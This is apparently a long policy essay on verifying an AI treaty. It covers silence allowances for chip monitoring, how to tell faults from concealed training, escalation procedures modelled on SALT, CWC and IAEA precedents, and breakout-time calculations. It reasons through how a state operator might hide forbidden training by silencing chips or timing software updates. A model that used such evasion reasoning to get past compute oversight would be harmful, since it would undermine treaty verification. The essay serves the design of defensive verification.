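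How long the allowance lasts depends on how quickly the operator deals with each fault:

days until the allowance runs out = allowance ÷ (faults per day × chips silenced per fault × hours of silence per fault)

| Silence per fault | Each fault silences one chip | Each fault silences a server of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 148 days | 18 days |
| 3.3 hours | 45 days | 5.6 days |
| 24 hours | 6.2 days | 18 hours |

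If each fault silences one chip for a day, an honest operator uses up the allowance in about six days. The silent hall uses it up in three and a half hours, so the rule catches it quickly. But the rule would also raise an alarm at every honest site within a week unless operators deal with each fault in much less than a day.

Lablup's median downtime was 1.9 hours when software restarted a failed job automatically and 3.3 hours when people restarted it by hand. But the operator can restart a job on a spare server, and the broken chip may stay silent for weeks. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. A chip that is away for two weeks uses 336 chip-hours of the allowance, so 21 such repairs would exhaust it.

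The solution is to stop counting time against the operator's allowance once the operator proves that the chip is off, because a chip without power can't train anything. If staff unplug a broken server within an hour or two and put it in a sealed cage that the verifier can check, the length of the repair no longer matters. Only the time taken to isolate the server counts, and the operator has more control over that.

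Sealing the cage also resolves a conflict between rationing and two provisions in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The draft requires 14 days' notice before any planned transfer of AI chips, and it treats broken chips as working until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction. Both provisions make sense, since falsely reporting chips as broken would be an easy way to build a secret stock. But without a way to stop the clock, they would count the treaty's own delays against the operator.

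A spare sensor would help even more. With 47 one-chip faults a day lasting 24 hours each, the average chip is silent 0.047% of the time. If each chip had two sensors that each failed this often, and the failures were independent, both would be silent for about half a chip-hour a day across the site, and the allowance would last more than 30 years. In practice the failures would not be fully independent. A power cut or a broken switch could stop both sensors, so the second needs its own network connection and a battery.

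Operators need spare chips as well as spare sensors. With 47 faults a day, about 47 chips will be out of service at any time if repairs take a day, and about 660 if they take two weeks. *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator of cluster failures, lets operators study how failure rate, recovery time and the number of spares are related. Spare chips also add computing power, so the verifier has to confirm they are off until the operator needs them.

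Negotiators still have to decide how often the allowance renews. If it renews every 30 days, a site where each fault silences one chip stays within it as long as the average silence is under five hours. If each fault silences a server of eight chips, the average has to be under 37 minutes, much shorter than Lablup's typical recovery time. Raising the allowance to 5% would raise that limit to about three hours. But it would also let a hidden run in the silent hall go on for 17 hours before an alarm, and a violator that used the full allowance every month could finish a forbidden run in 20 months instead of eight years.

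The allowance should apply to the state as a whole, because even 1% per site would let a state with ten sites hide a tenth of a forbidden run every month. But faults increase with the number of chips, while the treaty's limit stays fixed. If each fault silenced a chip for a day, a state with ten such sites and one shared 1% allowance would use it up in about 15 hours. The more chips a state has, the faster it must isolate faults, and beyond some size the rule would be workable only with backup sensors.

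These figures all assume that hidden training would achieve 40% of a chip's maximum speed. That is reasonable, since *AIReSim* cites 32% to 36% for GPT-4's training. A cautious verifier might assume 100%, which would cut the allowance to about 2,800 chip-hours. The silent hall could use that up in less than an hour and a half.

### Signs that separate a fault from a breach

Once the silence has become an alarm, the verifier has to find out what caused it.

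The time and place of each silence are known immediately. At 47 faults a day, each hall at the example site loses about one chip a day, so 2,000 chips that go silent in one hall within an hour did not fail independently. They must have a shared cause, such as a failed switch, a bad update, a power loss or the operator's decision to stop reporting. If one switch carries each hall's verdicts, and these switches fail as often as Alibaba's, the site would lose a hall's verdicts about once every three years. The chance that this hall's switch would fail on the same day that 12 of its chips reported a breach is about 1 in 60,000. The breach reports and the silence therefore probably have a common cause, which could be a secret run, a bad update or an honest operator's decision to shut down the hall.

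Power use during the silence helps distinguish a fault from a breach. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so 2,000 similar chips working hard draw up to 1.4 megawatts, not counting cooling. If a sealed meter on the hall's supply shows almost nothing, the chips were not training. If it shows the usual load, the chips were working and only the reports had stopped. An expired certificate would explain that as well as a secret run would, so the reading can't prove a breach. Baker and colleagues treat such sensors as a separate layer of verification that does not depend on the chip's own security, which makes them useful when a chip stops reporting.

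The verifier can also ask the operator to get the chips reporting again. After a network outage or an expired certificate, an honest operator should be able to do this and hand over the missing verdicts. This is easier if each chip numbers and signs its verdicts every hour and stores them until the verifier confirms receipt. A complete set of late verdicts would show what the chips did during the gap, and the treaty could then restore the chip-hours to the allowance. *MCCL* cites an average of 72 minutes for network slowdowns caused by congestion. If an outage of that length silenced the hall, it would use 2,400 chip-hours, a third of the allowance.

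A failed first restart is not evidence of a breach. In Lablup's records, automatic restarts eventually succeeded in only a third of the 12 cases, after 73 attempts in all. Finding the broken machine is usually quick. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures to test Meta's diagnostic tool, which identified the right server 97.8% of the time. Finding out why it failed can take longer. Meta's training was interrupted 37 times by numerical errors and silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong answers without any error message. Investigators needed several hours to several days to trace the causes. A treaty could reasonably require the operator to identify the failed equipment within hours, but it should allow days for an explanation.

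If a chip never responds again, the operator can hand it over for testing. If it fails on test equipment that both sides trust, the operator's explanation holds. A chip that works is more ambiguous, because some faults are intermittent, but 50 supposedly dead chips that all work would be hard to explain that way.

US proposals for tracking exported chips rely on physical checks in a similar way. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by a research center at Georgetown University, favors a system in which trusted servers signal each chip and time its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. A slow reply is weaker evidence because the chip may be far away or just on a slow network, and a missing reply is no evidence of where the chip is. CSET treats the system as a source of leads for physical inspections and stresses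 that it has significant shortcomings. One of the study's authors told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the location system in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. This supports checking all chips automatically and inspecting only the few that need explaining. By the same logic, a missing reply should lead to an inspection before an accusation.

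### The Russian stations that went quiet in 2019

The signs can also conflict. On August 8, 2019, an explosion at a Russian naval test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that Russia had seven stations that sample the air for radioactive particles and send their data to the CTBTO, the Vienna organization that monitors for nuclear tests under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

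The two stations nearest the explosion, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting on August 10. The Fiji Times reported that Russian officials told the CTBTO they had "communication and network issues". Two more stations, Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped on August 13, according to The Moscow Times (2019), and a station at Peleduy also went offline.

The pattern of outages cast suspicion on Russia. In DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*, the risk scientist Michael Schöppner said the outages could indicate that someone had deliberately switched off the stations in the path of the air from the site. The CTBTO's simulation showed the plume reaching Dubna on August 10, the day the station there went silent. But Bilibino is in far eastern Siberia, outside the area the simulation covered, so its outage fits this explanation poorly.

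Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) raised the question of how likely several stations are to fail at once by chance. If each station is out of order on 5% of days, the chance that at least four of the seven are out on the same day is about 1 in 5,000. This assumes that the failures are independent. Russia was in effect claiming that they were not, since a network problem can stop several stations at once.

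By August 20, Peleduy and Bilibino were working again and sending the missing data, and the head of the CTBTO praised the Russian operators' "excellent cooperation", TASS reported. The organization did not comment that day on two other silent stations, according to RFE/RL's *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuel Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast* (2019).

Nobody thought Russia had tested a nuclear bomb. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association suggested that it wanted to hide details of a missile's propulsion system, and said this was no legitimate reason to cut off the data. If Kimball was right, Russia silenced the monitors to protect a secret that had nothing to do with the treaty. The operator of a data center that does military work could silence its chips for the same kind of reason, and a rule that equated silence with forbidden training would be wrong in that case.

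### When a state refuses to send data

Sometimes a state stops the reports openly. In June 2022 Iran told the IAEA that it would remove the monitoring equipment installed under the 2015 nuclear deal, including 27 cameras. About 40 other cameras, required by a separate safeguards agreement, stayed in place, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. Murphy (2022) reported for Reuters that on June 9 inspectors took down cameras in Tehran and Esfahan and stored them there, with their recordings, under the agency's seal.

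Everyone knew why these cameras were silent, but the agency still did not know what had happened at the sites. The IAEA (2022) reported that month that it could no longer recover full knowledge of Iran's production of certain centrifuge parts since February 2021. According to The Jewish Press (2022), the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in September that even if Iran returned to the deal and released the recordings made before June, it would be very difficult to confirm that Iran's declared stock of centrifuges matched the earlier record.

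A gap in chip monitoring is easier to measure, because the verifier can multiply the number of silent chips by the hours they were silent to get the most computing they could have done. But that maximum grows quickly. In a period as long as the one Iran's recordings covered, from February 21, 2021 to June 8, 2022, the silent hall could finish more than 30 forbidden runs.

The START I treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991 and which was in force from 1994 to 2009, made withholding missile telemetry a breach in itself. Telemetry is the sensor data a missile broadcasts during a test flight, which the other side can use to check what the missile can do. Scher and colleagues note that the parties had to share almost all of it, along with any playback equipment and formatting information needed to interpret it. With a rule like this, the verifier doesn't need to prove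 what the missing data would have shown. The rule suits missile tests, which are rare and take months to prepare. Applied to 2.4 million verdicts a day, it would make every missing verdict a treaty violation, even when the cause was a broken cable.

Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to treat a state's refusal to cooperate. The treaty could presume that the refusal hides a real violation, as they say happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. The second option seems better for a first refusal, because a procedural violation is easy to prove and does not imply secret training. Presuming a real violation is more defensible once the state has used up its allowance and also turned down an inspection that would protect its secrets.

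The treaty has to distinguish a refusal from a failure. A chip could go silent because it broke, or because an outsider sabotaged it to make the prover look uncooperative. Refusal should mean that the verifier asked for something the prover was able to provide, such as a meter reading or a visit to the hall, and the prover said no.

### Switching off what nobody can verify

Under Article VII of the draft by Scher and colleagues, the owner of AI hardware has to power it off, without any finding of guilt, when the treaty's technical body concludes that its methods cannot give enough assurance about how the hardware is being used. Inspectors or other approved means then have to keep verifying that it stays off. The article also allows for a remote switch that would let the treaty's executive council disable chips if it cannot verify compliance.

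The draft presents this mainly as an answer to immature technology. It argues that current remote monitoring probably has flaws that chip owners could exploit, so chips should either have inspectors beside them or stay off until the technology improves. The article could naturally be extended to a hall that suddenly goes silent, but the text doesn't specify how many chips or hours would trigger it. A silence allowance could set that threshold. In the example, the duty to power off would begin three and a half hours after the hall went silent, as a precautionary pause with no finding against the prover.

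This gives the operator a reason to restore the reporting, since idle chips earn nothing until it works again. It is also fair to the honest operator in the example. That operator has already done most of what the article requires by shutting down the hall to look for a fault, and only needs to let the verifier confirm that the power is off.

Shutting down silent chips harms the prover even when it is innocent. Losing 2,000 chips for a few days would be a nuisance at a site with 100,000, but a broken switch higher in the network could silence the whole site, and shutting it all down might interrupt hospitals, banks or military systems that depend on it. Someone could also misuse a remote off switch. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

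The draft already requires agreement, perhaps too much. Its executive council starts with two members, the United States and China. The council can act only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. If the silent hall were in either country, that government could block the order to switch it off.

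## Escalating from a question to a sanction

Switching off a data hall is a drastic response to 12 reports that a bad software update may have caused. A treaty can instead list its responses in advance, from a private question to sanctions, and specify what justifies moving from one to the next. AI verification proposals describe such steps, but nobody has tried them on chips, so the evidence about how they work comes from nuclear and chemical arms control.

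### Five responses to an unclear finding

Baker and colleagues describe five ways a verifier can respond to inconclusive evidence, from least to most severe. They don't say when each response should end, so most of the last column is inference.

| Response | Who starts it | What it reveals | Main cost | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | The verifier | The prover's explanation and the records it offers | Staff time and delay | An explanation the verifier can check |
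| Focused investigation | The verifier | More results from the usual tests, at the suspect place | Money and disruption | Clear evidence of a breach, or a thorough search that finds none |
| More intrusive checks | The verifier, with the prover's cooperation | Longer test results and, at the extreme, the code | Possible loss of secrets | An answer to the question that prompted them |
| Precautionary pause | The verifier, in extreme cases | Only that the declared chips are off | Lost computing | The end of the investigation |
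| Partial penalty | The states that enforce the treaty | Nothing new | Harm to a state that may be innocent | A date or condition set in advance |

A request for clarification takes so little effort that the verifier can send one after every alarm. In a focused investigation, the verifier uses its usual methods more intensively in one place, for example by interviewing more staff or checking more chips. The IAEA does something similar when it re-establishes a nuclear plant's whole inventory, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues see some benefit in the expense, because it gives the prover a reason to avoid careless errors.

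More intrusive checks expose information that the treaty normally protects. A compliance test that usually answers yes or no could give a longer answer. Even a few kilobytes could leak an algorithm or some of the training data, though not the weights of a large model, which might fill terabytes. The parties could also let people read the prover's records directly, starting with the prover's own employees. In the worst case, the verifier's staff would read the code and learn any secrets it contains.

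A precautionary pause stops a possible breach on the declared chips but provides little evidence about what they did before, so it doesn't have to wait for the first three steps. If the silent hall is still drawing full power, the verifier may need a pause before the prover has answered any questions.

### Penalties without proof

Baker and colleagues suggest responding to an ambiguous breach with either part of a penalty or the whole penalty applied with some probability. This is meant to deter a state from committing many ambiguous breaches that add up to a significant one. Such penalties seem unjust, however, because they fall on a state that nobody has proved guilty.

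Suppose a state splits a forbidden project into ten pieces. Each piece is worth 3 to the state and leaves the verifier only 50% sure that anything happened. If the treaty punishes a state only when the verifier is 80% sure, the state gains 30 and loses nothing. If the state instead loses 4 for every unresolved incident, it loses 40 in total, and the project is no longer worthwhile.

A penalty of 40 imposed with 10% probability after each incident would have the same average. The violator would have a 65% chance of being penalized at least once. An innocent state with one unresolved incident would have a 10% chance of receiving a penalty of 40 for something it did not do. Few governments would accept random punishment, so small, certain penalties seem more practical.

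Even those penalties could be unfair over time. An honest site with one unresolved false alarm a year would accumulate penalties of 40 in a decade, as much as the violator. The penalty should therefore apply only to incidents beyond the yearly allowance for false alarms. It should also hurt a violator more than an honest operator. Extra monitoring does this well because it inconveniences an honest operator but makes the next piece of a hidden project harder to conceal.

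The parties would have to agree on these terms before any alarm. Daley describes a monitoring agreement in which the US and China decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences are. Deciding in advance is even more important when a breach is unproven, because the accused state could easily dismiss a penalty invented afterward as arbitrary.

### A draft treaty that ends in force

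The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has fewer steps and goes much further. Under Article XI, any member can raise a concern about another by notifying that state, the treaty's director-general and its executive council. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to provide clarification. If that doesn't resolve the matter, the complaining state can ask the council for help, which may include a challenge inspection.

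The council can ask its technical staff to compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If it decides that a violation took place, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

The draft treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Article XII lets a member take protective actions, including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware, when credible evidence shows that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. Except in emergencies, the member must first try other measures, such as trade sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the action to take territory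 or change a government. The council reviews whether each action is necessary and proportionate.

A member can act under Article XII without the council's permission, which matters because the United States and China can each veto a finding of a violation. If the example site were in China and China blocked a finding, the United States would have only its own sanctions and protective actions. A dispute between the two most important members could therefore go from an unsatisfactory answer to unilateral action with very few steps in between. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling, but accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

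Much of Article XI comes from the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Article IX of that convention gives a state up to 10 days to answer a request for clarification. Scher and colleagues cut this to five because digital developments spread quickly, and they say even five may be too long. The convention's Article XIV is their model for the council's role in settling disputes, and Article XII is their model for the council's power to call for sanctions.

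The Chemical Weapons Convention does not provide for military action by individual members. Trapp (2019) explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that members can recommend collective measures against a violator, but that the use of force remains a matter for the Security Council.

The draft also leaves out some useful details from the convention. A reply must contain enough information to answer the concern and explain how that information resolves it. If the reply is inadequate, the council can have a group of experts examine all the available data. A state under suspicion can also ask the council to clarify its own case. An AI treaty should copy this last provision, because it would let the operator of the silent hall report the problem and ask for help before anyone made an accusation.

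### The 12 reports under the first two steps

At the example site, the verifier begins with a private request for clarification. The verifier identifies the 12 chips and the hour of each report, and asks what work the operator had scheduled on them, what had changed that day and why the hall then stopped reporting. It also asks for the hall's power readings, which could show whether the chips are still running. It doesn't have to say which test the chips failed.

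Suppose the prover acknowledges the request within a few hours and answers on the second day. It says the operator had started installing an approved update, the first 12 chips to receive it reported a breach, and engineers shut down the hall to find out why. It also supplies the update log and the job schedule, neither of which reveals a model.

The verifier can check part of this explanation against its own records, because each attestation identifies the software a chip was running. If only those 12 chips had the new version, the records fit the explanation. If all 2,000 had it, or none did, the prover has more to explain. Even a good fit doesn't prove innocence, because an operator could time an update to cover for a secret run. The verifier therefore opens a focused investigation.

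Technicians first test the update by running the same permitted job under the old and new software. They do this in a trusted cluster, a small computing facility that both sides have checked and that releases only agreed results. If the new software reports a breach and the old software doesn't, the update is faulty.

The verifier then looks for hidden training by re-running short samples of the operator's declared work. Suppose the operator declared 200 jobs in the hall over the past two weeks, and five of those declarations are false and hide a secret run. Assume that re-running a sample from a job always exposes a false declaration.

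| Jobs sampled | Chance of finding at least one false declaration | Time on a trusted cluster of 64 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (a routine 1% check) | 5% | 15 minutes |
| 20 | 41% | 2.5 hours |
| 100 | 97% | 12.5 hours |

These times are based on each sample taking eight chips one hour. Sampling half the jobs continuously at every site would take too much computing time, but it is reasonable in one hall after an alarm.

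If the update proves faulty and all 100 samples match their declarations, the verifier can close the case, record the 12 reports as false positives and require a corrected update. If a sample doesn't match, the verifier has reason to ask for more intrusive checks on that job, such as a longer test result. The hardest outcome is when the samples match but nobody can reproduce the fault. The verifier should then record the incident as unresolved and watch the hall more closely, since one unexplained incident is poor grounds for a penalty.

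### What the US-Soviet commission could settle

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union created a permanent body, the Standing Consultative Commission, to handle doubts about compliance with SALT I, their first agreements limiting nuclear missiles and missile defenses. Each side appointed a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. The commission met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call a special session.

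The SALT I Standing Consultative Commission kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Sidney Graybeal, a former US commissioner, defended this rule in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He said it let the two sides discuss an ambiguous event without outsiders immediately concluding that someone had violated the agreement, and settle sensitive questions without exposing intelligence sources.

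One of these questions concerned silos of an unfamiliar design that the United States found under construction at Soviet launch sites in 1973. SALT I prohibited new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, but the Soviets said these silos were hardened control posts for launching missiles from other silos. Discussions continued while US intelligence collected more evidence. That evidence supported the Soviet explanation, and the United States closed the matter in early 1977.

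The commission also dealt with a violation that the Soviets admitted. In early 1976 they had to dismantle 51 old launchers to make room for new submarine missiles. Before the Americans could raise the problem, the Soviets acknowledged that they had not finished 41 of them on time. They promised to finish by June 1 and agreed to a US demand that no more submarines with the replacement missiles begin sea trials until then. They kept both promises. The sea-trial restriction is a good model for a limited pause because it stopped only the activity that would have let the Soviets benefit from being late.

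The commission failed to settle a dispute over a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The 1972 ABM Treaty on missile defenses allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, so that neither side could use them to defend its whole territory. The Krasnoyarsk radar was almost 3,000 miles from the northeastern Soviet border, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

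US intelligence detected a Soviet radar in Siberia in July 1983, and the American commissioner told his Soviet counterpart that it violated the ABM Treaty. The Soviets said the radar was for tracking objects in space. The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* describes a classified US report that concluded the radar could not track space launches.

The two sides then argued for years. In July 1988 Moscow offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or 10 years, but still denied that it had violated the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Washington rejected compromises and demanded that the radar be completely destroyed. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said the dispute had become a matter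 of "face", with the Americans determined to get an admission that the Soviets were determined not to give.

Foreign ministers eventually resolved the dispute. In September 1989, Eduard Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that the station was an early-warning radar, built there for convenience and to save money. Arms Control Wonk (2019) attributes the Soviet change of course to Gorbachev's need for a treaty reducing nuclear forces, which the radar was holding up. In October, Shevardnadze publicly called the station "an open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

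The silo and radar disputes both began with an innocent Soviet explanation for something American satellites or other intelligence had found. Consultation worked for the silos because the explanation was true and the United States could gradually confirm it. The explanation for the Krasnoyarsk radar was false, and the Soviet Union could not correct it without admitting a serious violation.

Politics had also changed by then. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes how the Reagan administration gave the commission a much smaller role in its first term, and how press reports of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, Richard Perle, an assistant defense secretary, dismissed the commission as "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" and said, "The problem is violations." That was unfair to a body that had handled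 the late launchers well, but he was right that discussion among experts rarely makes a government confess. An AI commission would be most useful for faults, misunderstandings and minor breaches that a state can admit without much harm to itself.

### The missed chemical weapons deadlines

The Chemical Weapons Convention has formal procedures for noncompliance, but its members have often preferred informal ones. The most important example concerns the destruction of old stockpiles, which had a final deadline of April 29, 2012, with no further extension allowed. At the end of 2011, Russia still had about 16,000 tons of chemical weapons and the United States about 3,000, according to *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014). Libya was also going to miss the deadline, after an equipment failure and a civil war.

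The members negotiated for more than a year before adopting a response in December 2011. They told the three states to keep destroying their weapons, set completion dates, report regularly and accept visits. The word "compliance" appeared only twice in the text, both times in the preamble. Trapp approves of this approach because amending the convention would have made the delay seem normal, and invoking the article on sanctions would have damaged cooperation with the states that still had weapons to destroy.

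Iran objected that the decision did not recognize the situation as noncompliance, report it to the United Nations or set a strict time limit. The objection had some merit, because the American plan ran until September 2023, more than 11 years after the deadline. But the United States finished in July 2023, and a formal condemnation would not obviously have sped up its destruction plants.

Leniency was relatively safe here because the late states had declared their stockpiles, inspectors could watch them shrink, and each month of delay left fewer weapons. An AI treaty could be similarly lenient with a state that is late in fitting sensors to its data centers, provided the unmonitored chips stay off. A secret training run is different because each day of delay brings it closer to completion.

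The preference for informal solutions also had a drawback. Trapp reports that for about 15 years the convention's executive council delayed or avoided decisions whenever its members could not agree, although its rules let a two-thirds majority decide. Some observers called this a "culture of deferral". The council in the draft AI treaty would be more vulnerable to this because it has no majority vote to fall back on.

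### Delay, haste and the threat of force

A violator can benefit from a procedure with many steps by using all the time allowed at each one. The silo question took until 1977 to settle, and the Krasnoyarsk dispute lasted six years. Even the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has written deadlines, allows up to 12 days for a first answer that goes through the council. A member with an unresolved concern must then wait until day 60 to call a special conference, unless it considers the matter urgent. Silos and radars take years to build, but a forbidden run in the silent hall could finish in about two weeks.

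The best remedy is to make each missed deadline start the next step automatically. A focused investigation should not need a council vote, and a prover that sends a partial answer on the last day should not get a new deadline. Graybeal recommended raising a question as soon as the facts are clear, because delay creates suspicion and may encourage the other side to test how much it can get away with.

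Escalating too quickly is also risky, because an honest operator may need more than five days to find a fault. Suppose a treaty covers 50 sites, each site has one false alarm a year, and one in ten of the faults behind them takes more than five days to diagnose. The council would then receive about five disputes a year in which nobody had broken the rules. In each, a government would have accused a rival power and might find it hard to back down.

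Deadlines can be short if missing one leads only to the next step in the escalation. A prover that has handed over its logs but can't yet explain the fault should face a focused investigation, which can begin while its engineers are still looking for the cause. The case should go to the council only if the prover withholds records or the investigation finds evidence of a breach. Keeping the early steps private would also help both governments accept an innocent explanation without embarrassment.

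The threat of force is harder to defend. A treaty that reveals the location of a state's AI chips to its rivals and also authorizes attacks on them worsens the tradeoff between transparency and security. Daley, citing Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, treats this tradeoff as a reason arms control is rare. Under Article XII, members also agree not to retaliate against a measured protective action. The United States and China would each have to promise in advance to tolerate a strike on its own data centers, and neither is likely to sign or keep such a promise.

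Scher and colleagues reply that states may use force whether or not a treaty mentions it, citing the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They argue that writing the threat down makes it a clearer deterrent and allows the treaty to set limits. Refusing to join would not protect a state, because Article XII also covers nonmembers.

Those are reasonable arguments for limiting force, but they don't justify using it in response to a chip's alarm. The draft requires "credible evidence" before a protective action but doesn't specify whether a noncompliant verdict would qualify. It should state that neither a verdict nor a failure to report is enough without independent evidence of a dangerous project. In the earlier example, an alarm alone meant only a 1.5% chance of a real breach.

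## Keeping the investigation shorter than the breakout time

An investigation can prevent a violation only if it ends before the suspected training run does. The breakout time is how long a violator needs to complete the forbidden activity after starting it. Scher and colleagues use the term for the time between a group's first attempt to create superintelligence and its success. Nobody can calculate that time because nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would take. For a disputed training run, it is more useful to define breakout time narrowly, as the time the suspect chips need to reach the treaty's limit.

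breakout time = (limit − operations already done) ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

The table assumes a run that starts from nothing and a utilisation of 40%.

| Suspect chips | Limit of 10^24 operations | Limit of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Silent hall (2,000 example chips) | 14.5 days | 4 years |
| Whole site (100,000 example chips) | 6.9 hours | 29 days |
| 2,000 NVIDIA B200s | 6.4 days | 21 months |
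| 100,000 NVIDIA B200s | 3.1 hours | 13 days |

The example chip is about as fast as an H100. The newer B200 performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second at the same 16-bit precision. It is about twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so a violator could halve the B200 times by training that way. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts 8-bit operations in full. The cluster size is realistic, since some of the failure data that Meta published in 2026 came from training on 100,000 GPUs.

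Raising the limit a hundredfold gives inspectors a hundred times as long, but it also permits runs a hundred times as large.

Undeclared sites are a harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A hidden site near that size could reach 10^24 operations in three days, possibly before inspectors located it.

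### What the sums leave out

The training run may have started long before the alarm. If it had already gone on secretly for ten days, only four and a half days would be left. The verifier won't know when the run started, so it should count from the last time the hall passed a reliable check.

The violator may also start from an existing model. The draft treaty separately limits further training of models that predate it to 10^23 operations. The hall could reach that limit in 35 hours, and the whole site could reach it in 42 minutes.

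Better algorithms also shorten the breakout time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the hall could match today's 14.5-day run in 4.8 days next year and 1.6 days the year after. The draft bans such research, but the ban may not stop all of it. *AI Breakout Time*, an essay from September 2026, adds that AI models help researchers build their successors, so progress speeds up as it approaches a dangerous level. Nuclear breakout lacks this feedback, because enriched uranium doesn't help anyone enrich more.

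Once a training run is finished, copying a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes. After that, switching off the data hall no longer contains the model.

However, Scher and colleagues set the 10^24 limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, so reaching it would not in itself be a catastrophe. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much compute to train. The time until a violation causes real harm is therefore probably longer than the table suggests, though nobody can say by how much.

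### How long existing procedures take

The draft treaty allows five days for clarification and 24 hours for access, and it sets no time limit on the council debate, so six days or more can pass before inspectors enter. The next table compares this delay with those in two nuclear precedents by counting the forbidden runs that suspect chips could finish during each one.

| Procedure or goal | Hall, limit of 10^24 | Whole site, limit of 10^24 | Whole site, limit of 10^26 |
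|---|---|---|---|
| Draft AI treaty: 6 days, plus debate | 0.4 | 21 | 0.2 |
| Iran deal: 24 days | 1.7 | 83 | 0.8 |
| IAEA goal: 1 month | 2.1 | 104 | 1.0 |
| IAEA goal: 3 months | 6.3 | 315 | 3.1 |
| IAEA goal: 1 year | 25 | 1,261 | 13 |

The 24 days come from the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. The deal's text is attached to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015). Experts from both American parties had urged that inspectors be able to visit any site without delay, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections*, but the final deal allowed delays.

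Under that text, the IAEA first told Iran why it was suspicious and asked for an explanation. If the answer didn't settle the matter, the agency could request access. The two then had 14 days to agree on a solution, as The Tower reported. If they failed, a Joint Commission of the deal's members had seven days to advise on what Iran should do, and Iran had three more days to do it. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the commission's formal role was only to "advise" on the "necessary means".

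The whole process could take much longer than 24 days. A letter in The Washington Times (2015) pointed out that the exchange of questions and answers before the access request had no time limit, so Iran might stall for months.

A 24-day wait was more tolerable for uranium than it would be for AI. The deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb, so one access dispute would use up about 7% of the breakout time. At the silent hall, the same procedure would outlast the breakout time by more than nine days. Inspectors can also find uranium particles on surfaces long after the material is gone, while an operator can erase a model in minutes.

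### How the IAEA chose its time limits

The IAEA estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn diverted nuclear material into metal parts for a bomb. It uses that estimate to set a goal for how quickly it should detect the diversion.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 7 days to 3 weeks | 1 month |
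| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

According to Cochran, the agency's rule is that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The agency pessimistically assumes that the state already has every facility it needs for secret conversion, has tested the process (for example, on dummy parts), and has built and tested the rest of the bomb.

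The match is loose, since a state that diverted plutonium metal could finish in about a third of the month the goal allows. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) described a wide range of expert views on how to define timeliness and how much of it the system needs. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2017), the agency in practice puts more weight on whether inspectors have checked enough material than on whether they did so on time. Missing either goal is not in itself evidence of diversion.

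The basic method carries over to AI fairly well. A treaty could assume that a suspect state has its chips in place, has prepared its data, and has tested its code in runs too small to need approval. Only the computing would then remain, and its duration is easy to calculate. The treaty would set a time limit for each class of data center, as nuclear safeguards do for each grade of nuclear material.

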